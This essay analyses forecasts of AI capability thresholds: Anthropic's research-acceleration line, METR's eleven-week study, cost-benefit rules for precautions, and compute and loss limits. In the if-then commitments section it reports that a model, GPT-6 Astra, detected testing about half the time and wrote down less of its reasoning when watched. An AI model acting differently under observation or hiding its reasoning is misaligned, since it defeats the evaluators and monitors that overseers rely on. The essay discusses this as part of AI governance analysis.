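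The two statements about Astra came 25 days apart, and the model may have had the ability before either, because a model gains its abilities in training and its developer discovers them afterwards through tests. The February date is even less certain because OpenAI was acting as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been below the line, and the first model above it may have come later. The seven months between the February and September verdicts therefore don't measure how long AI took to get from one level to the other.

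Trends in hacking ability haven't reliably predicted such dates either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates how quickly the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles. It has revised that estimate, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported progress ahead of the institute's earlier trend. As with software tasks, a shorter doubling time can bring a forecast date forward by a year or more.

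### A line defined by a rate of progress

OpenAI and Anthropic also worry about AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework warned that a model able to improve itself could cause a burst of progress that would "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The danger here is how fast abilities improve, which testing one model can't measure.

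Anthropic's current policy has a line for this, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes in detail. Anthropic can cross it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which Anthropic defines as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years" at the baseline rate. This second route comes with several conditions:

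- The comparison is with the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automating research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.
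- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can declare the line crossed before the data show it.

The policy also distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. For example, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved. His estimate assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. Even if he is right, bottlenecks such as the compute and time that experiments take could have kept the pace of progress from doubling.

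A line defined by a rate is also awkward for a policy that assesses models one at a time. Anthropic's February risk report argued that the danger from automated research was low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that this argument didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic already had when the review was published in May. METR also distrusted the report's survey of Anthropic staff.

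### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the line by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking it hadn't. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. The next estimates were lower. thezvi reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7 times.

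The study behind METR's estimate that the pace had doubled, published on 5 November, was much more thorough. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic improvements, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a few of their data requests.

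The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models rose on the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in the two rates. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 also reflects all the other evidence METR had seen.

METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 from the Haiku card because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had not otherwise changed. So outsiders who rely on released models will usually notice an acceleration months after the developer could have.

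Toby Ord thinks the scores support a smaller speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4 after allowing for Mythos's much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. It also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a speed-up of about two. That makes the result less likely to depend on one analytical choice, but it doesn't fully answer Ord's objection, which is about how to interpret the jump.

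Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with other companies' models instead of with earlier Anthropic models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models. If Anthropic was catching up, its earlier pace was unusually slow and makes a poor baseline. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high, along with the index's focus on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

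### Why the cause matters

A doubled pace counts under Anthropic's policy only if AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of it. If the company had started to increase its training compute much faster, its models would have improved faster without any help from AI, and the line would not have been crossed. METR was confident that compute growth hadn't sped up in this way, which removes the most obvious explanation other than AI. Someone who forecast the crossing by extending the trend in training compute would therefore have missed it.

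METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure of the figure and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the contributions simply add together, a pace of 1.9 times the old one includes about 0.7 from AI and 0.2 from everything else. Without AI, Anthropic would then be improving at about 1.2 times its old pace, and the current pace is only about 1.6 times that. The policy calls for comparing the current pace with both Anthropic's past record and what Anthropic would expect without AI's help, so the same data could be almost at the line by the first standard and well short of it by the second.

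The rival explanation, that faster spending drove the gains, also appears in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI. This explanation may be compatible with METR's finding, which concerns training compute. Companies also use compute to run experiments and coding agents. Spending more on agents both raises a company's compute bill and automates more of its research, so the spending and automation explanations partly overlap.

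Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public now has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he says that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

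### When the pace doubled

Even with all the data, the date of the crossing would depend on how the pace changed and how Anthropic measured it. An average of 1.9 times the old pace over the year from October 2025 could have come about in different ways. If the pace jumped to 1.9 times the old pace at the start and stayed there, it never doubled. If it rose steadily from the old pace, it doubled in the spring of 2026 and reached 2.8 times the old pace by the end of those twelve months.

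The steady rise itself allows two dates for the crossing. Anthropic's definition compares a year's progress with two years' worth at the baseline pace. A company that uses the current pace would date the crossing to when the pace passed twice the baseline. One that adds up the past year's progress would date it about six months later, in the autumn, at the end of the first twelve-month period to contain two years' worth.

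Ordinary scatter in scores adds to the delay. If the pace of progress on the Epoch index doubled, it would take about five months for models to score above the usual scatter around the old trend. Those models would also reflect research done some months earlier.

Cotra based her view that Anthropic had already crossed the line on her METR colleagues' study and the policy's wording. Her reading is reasonable if the policy requires only a best estimate of about a factor of two. It is weaker if the policy requires proof, because the confidence interval starts at 1.5. Many forecasters brought their dates forward after the study, though a factor of 1.9 would have given them nearly the same reason to do so as a factor of 2.1.

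McCandlish replied on the day METR's report came out that many of its conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood in relation to the policy, and announce new safety and security measures.

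### Anthropic's declaration

Anthropic announced its verdict sooner, in documents for its sale of shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions:

| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
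| 10 November | It had determined that the threshold was met |

The November 10 determination rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", which is a reason to look ahead. By the time test scores proved that the pace had doubled, the faster research would have been under way for months.

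Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before that filing. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain, and that the model didn't seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff. Zinner points out that both documents can be right, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote again on 30 November that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon.

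A verdict based on expectations is a forecast, so the crossing Anthropic declared on 10 November may not have happened yet. Outsiders have less evidence to check this forecast against than they have for METR's estimate. METR lists forecasts of future models' results among the material it couldn't describe because of the redactions, and Anthropic hasn't specified which future models it means, how much they will speed up its research, or when.

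## Acting before a threshold whose date is unknown

Anthropic declared its threshold met because of models it had not yet built, without waiting for proof that its research pace had doubled. Whether acting that early is sensible or wasteful depends on how burdensome the precaution is, how much harm it would prevent, and how likely the threshold is to be crossed in the meantime. A decision-maker can estimate all of these without knowing the date.

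### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of acting

Suppose a company is choosing between adopting a precaution now and adopting it a year from now. Waiting saves c, the cost of having the precaution for that year. But if the crossing comes during the year, the company is unprepared and the damage is D. With a yearly hazard rate of h, waiting costs about hD on average, so the company should act now if

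h > c / D

In the earlier example, the hazard rate was 7% a year with effective compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. The precaution is then worth having if a year of it costs less than 7% of D. If an unprepared crossing would do $10 billion of damage, the company should be willing to pay up to $700 million. (A company that can revise its decision only once a year should instead use 10%, the chance of a crossing over the full year.)

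D includes only the damage that the precaution would prevent. A safeguard that would prevent half the damage is worth half as much.

The right choice can change even if nothing happens. In the example, a company for which c is 15% of D should wait at first but act after about 13 months, when the hazard rate passes 15%, even though an uneventful year may look like a reason to relax.

### Precautions that take time

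A developer can't secure a data centre overnight, and a government may need years to pass a law and train inspectors. If a precaution has a lead time of two years, starting it a year late leaves a gap in protection that begins two years from now. The hazard rate that matters is therefore the one on the date when the precaution would take effect. These are the figures for the example:

| Lead time | Hazard rate when the precaution takes effect | Chance that the crossing comes first |
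|---|---|---|
| None | 7% a year | 0% |
| 1 year | 14% a year | 10% |
| 2 years | 25% a year | 26% |
| 3 years | 40% a year | 46% |

The company that should act at 15% could wait 13 months if its precaution worked immediately. If the precaution takes two years to put in place, the company should have started 11 months ago. If it has to pay up front, it should also allow for the 26% chance that the threshold is crossed before the precaution is ready and the money is wasted. That lowers the 25% to about 19%, still above the 15% at which it should act.

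Preparation can shorten the lead time. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan argue that the US government should start now on policies that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be overblown, so that it can slow automated AI research later if necessary. In the example, cutting the lead time from two years to six months would give the company another seven months before it had to decide.

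The other option is to slow AI progress, which Amodei (2026) called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. If compute in the example grew half as fast, the hazard rate two years from now would be 7% instead of 25%.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect with the AI Futures Project's model. If the rule applied from January 2027 to every improvement, however small, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment,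 which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company continued it. Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run by six weeks, but in the model this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

Delays this short mainly help with precautions that are nearly ready. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risks very small, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. Amodei is more optimistic that careful development can make the risks very small, and he opposes a pause. Part of their disagreement is therefore about how long precautions take to prepare, which a better forecast of AI progress wouldn't settle.

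### When a better date would change the decision

A better forecast is useful only if it could move the hazard rate from one side of c/D to the other. Suppose D is $1 billion, and a company has two equally plausible models of AI progress, one giving a hazard rate of 2% and the other 12%:

| Cost of a year's precaution | Best choice at 2% | Best choice at 12% | Most the company should pay to learn which is right |
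|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Act | Act | Nothing |
| $100 million | Wait | Act | $10 million |
| $200 million | Wait | Wait | Nothing |

In the middle row, a company that doesn't know which model is right should use the average of 7% and wait, at an expected cost of $70 million. If it knew, it would wait in one case and act in the other, at an average cost of $60 million. In the other two rows, it would do the same thing whichever model was right.

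People who disagree about dates can therefore often agree on what to do. Someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 and someone who expects them in 2030 should both want to start now on a precaution that takes three years to put in place.

If the damage could include human extinction, c/D is tiny, and the rule favours acting at almost any hazard rate. People then mostly argue about c and whether the precaution would work. Amodei rejects a pause because it would postpone great benefits, such as new medicines, and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If he is right about authoritarian states, a pause by one country would sacrifice a great deal and prevent little of the damage.

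### Safety margins and repeated tests

A developer can set its alarm below the dangerous level to leave itself time to respond. This *safety margin* has to cover the ability that models gain between tests and while the developer prepares safeguards.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company was to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold step takes about seven months. On the benchmark curve used earlier, models gain about nine index points in that time. If a score of 50% is dangerous, a model could score 19% at one test and its successor 59% at the next. To be sure the alarm went off before a model reached 50%, Anthropic would have to set it at 14% or lower. If the safeguards then took another year to build, the alarm would have to be set at 0.8%, which a 100-question test can't distinguish from zero.

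These margins assume that ability follows the curve. If a dangerous ability appeared as abruptly as in Zhao and colleagues' small networks, the developer would get no warning from the last safe model's score, however low they had set the alarm threshold. Fine-tuning that model on examples of the task might reveal the ability earlier, but in tests by Snell and colleagues this gave only a few months' notice.

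### If-then commitments

In an *if-then commitment*, a developer promises to take a certain precaution before going further if a model shows a certain ability. The developer doesn't need to predict a date, and it pays for the precaution only if the ability appears. But if the ability appears suddenly, the developer already has a dangerous model when it learns that the condition is met. It can stop using the model at once, but a safeguard that takes a year to build won't be ready unless work on it began earlier, and starting early requires an estimate of the hazard rate.

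A developer may also abandon its promise. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Competition raises c in the decision rule because a company that holds back while its rivals don't loses customers, investors and researchers to them.

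A third way to act without a date is to apply safeguards when tests can't rule out a crossing, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Under the decision rule, the safeguards are worth having when q, the chance that the model has already crossed the threshold, is greater than c/D, the cost of the safeguards divided by the damage they would prevent. A company that rules out a crossing once q falls below 5% is therefore using the right standard only if the safeguards cost 5% of that damage. If the safeguards cost little and the harm would be very serious, the company should demand much stronger evidence before it rules out a crossing.

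This approach handles a jump better than the others, provided the company tests each new model before using it and the tests work. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. So uncertainty about a model leads to precaution only if the company has committed to a particular response.

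### Compute triggers in law

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training it, which makes compute a convenient trigger for legal duties. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Biden administration issued a framework with a trigger at 10²⁶ FLOP shortly before leaving office, and the Trump administration later dropped it.

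These triggers are levels of the input itself, so a forecaster can predict from the trend when models will cross them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would do so. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release. They then divided this share between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023:

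| Trigger | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

A threefold range is narrow for a forecast almost four years ahead, and a regulator could use it to decide how many staff to hire. The law may cover a different number of models, because some developers won't offer theirs in Europe and the EU can change the trigger. The data also leave out many less prominent models, so the true count could be higher.

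Kumar and Manning also considered a trigger that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The median forecast for this trigger stays at 14 to 16 new models a year, which would make a regulator's workload much steadier.

Neither kind of trigger tracks capability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP can do what took 10²⁶ only 15 months earlier, and its developer avoids the fixed trigger's extra requirements. A small model trained mainly on biology could be dangerous in that field with far less compute. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the moving trigger stops covering a frontier model after 17 months, although the model is as capable as ever. Compute is more useful for deciding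 which models a regulator should test than for deciding which are dangerous.

### Limits on loss

A limit on loss would cover gains from better training methods as well as from more compute. Tenobrus, a METR researcher quoted by thezvi, considers it much better than a limit on compute, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November, he proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as the loss falls, partly because more capable models are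 better at recognising tests. He also doubts that safety research will advance quickly enough to let developers speed up pretraining as much as AI could make possible.

The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, set out a broader version in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and those limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold, and the first criteria would concern whether people can still monitor the models. Loss would be one of several measures.

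A limit on loss is attractive mainly because developers don't have to know which ability is dangerous. They could set a limit just above 0.70 without knowing what models can do below it. They can also often estimate a large model's loss from smaller training runs, so they could stop before crossing the limit. With a limit on test scores, they might not find out they had crossed it until afterwards.

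Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Cotra calls loss a natural metric to build limits around. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman promised to share the company's progress on a common set of test data. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei also welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure of capability. Anthropic has not published its models' losses, and Mowshowitz points out that securities law may prevent it from doing so until 14 December because it has just sold shares to the public.

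Most details of the proposed limits are still missing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that didn't. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the monitoring milestone is also undefined. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" and wrote that the details will matter a lot, in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

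Without a milestone, nobody can estimate how long the limit would delay developers. At the recent pace, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. If a successor to today's monitors took three years to develop, a limit at 0.70 would hold developers back for more than two and a half years, and they would be increasingly tempted to abandon the limit. If the milestone were easy to reach, the limit would hardly slow them down.

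A limit on loss also does not cover later training or reasoning at run time. If Ivanov's estimate for open models holds for the leading companies, their models would still gain about seven points a year on the Epoch index at a constant loss. That is half the usual pace, so the limit would give developers more time.

Developers now compete to lower their loss, but a company close to the limit would want its measured loss to be high. It could leave out training data that resembles the test text, which would raise the measured loss without making the model much less capable at other things. Diario TI notes that outsiders can't verify even the published figures, because the test text is private. An independent evaluator could make this kind of manipulation harder by measuring every model on several secret texts.

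According to Diario TI, OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI relies on an agreement among developers, while Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block training or deployment. An agreement carries legal risks. According to Finance.ua's *Користувачі ChatGPT, Claude, Grok та Gemini подали позов проти розробників ШІ*, users of four chatbots have filed a class action claiming that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development. The plaintiffs accept that safety may require a slowdown but object to companies arranging it privately. Amodei has acknowledged the antitrust risk and hopes for a government exemption, whereas Altman sees no need to wait for one.

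### Cooperation when nobody knows the threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty about a threshold affects cooperation. Groups of ten people played a game for real money. Each player could buy chips for a common pool, and everyone suffered a large loss if the pool ended up too small. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips, while others knew only that the number was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely.

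Groups that knew the threshold usually collected enough to meet it, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference as long as the players knew the threshold.

The players' incentives explain the result. Suppose the loss is €15 per player and one more chip costs its buyer €1. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, the next chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the next chip has about a 1% chance of being the one that reaches it. The chip is then worth 15 cents to its buyer and €1.50 to the whole group, so each player does better by keeping the euro, even though the group loses more than €1 on average as a result.

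With these stakes, buying the chip becomes worthwhile when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 15 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found a similar dividing line. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow, but almost always failed when it was wide. So a better estimate of a threshold might not improve cooperation until the remaining uncertainty is small enough, and then might improve it a lot.

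AI developers face a similar conflict between private and shared interests. Suppose a year's delay would cost a developer $10 billion, and crossing the threshold unprepared would do $1 trillion of damage, of which the developer would bear $100 billion. The delay is worthwhile for society at any hazard rate above 1%, but for the developer only above 10%, so at the 7% in the example the developer would carry on.

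In some ways cooperation is harder for developers than it was for the players. The players knew that the threshold existed and that everyone would lose the same amount, while developers disagree about both. A generous player could make up for a selfish one, but a single developer that keeps going could cross a dangerous threshold however much the others hold back. The uncertainty about AI thresholds often covers several orders of magnitude, which is probably far more than cooperation could withstand.

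Developers also have some advantages. Only a few are at the frontier, they deal with one another repeatedly, and independent evaluators inside the companies could report who is keeping to an agreement. Such reports could help with OpenAI's complaint that it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

Everyone also knows where an agreed limit is, even if nobody knows where the danger starts. But in the experiments, people cooperated because they were certain to lose heavily if they missed a known threshold. A developer loses nothing by crossing an agreed limit unless someone checks and imposes a penalty. A law that let a government block training once a model's loss reached a fixed value would be much closer to the version of the game in which groups succeeded.

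Countries outside the agreement are a further problem, though their progress partly depends on the countries inside it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. It concludes that the United States could slow down without necessarily losing its lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new advances to copy. This argument supports slowing down for some months without China's agreement. But if safety research needs many years, as Lifland expects, the United States would lose its lead long before the research was finished.
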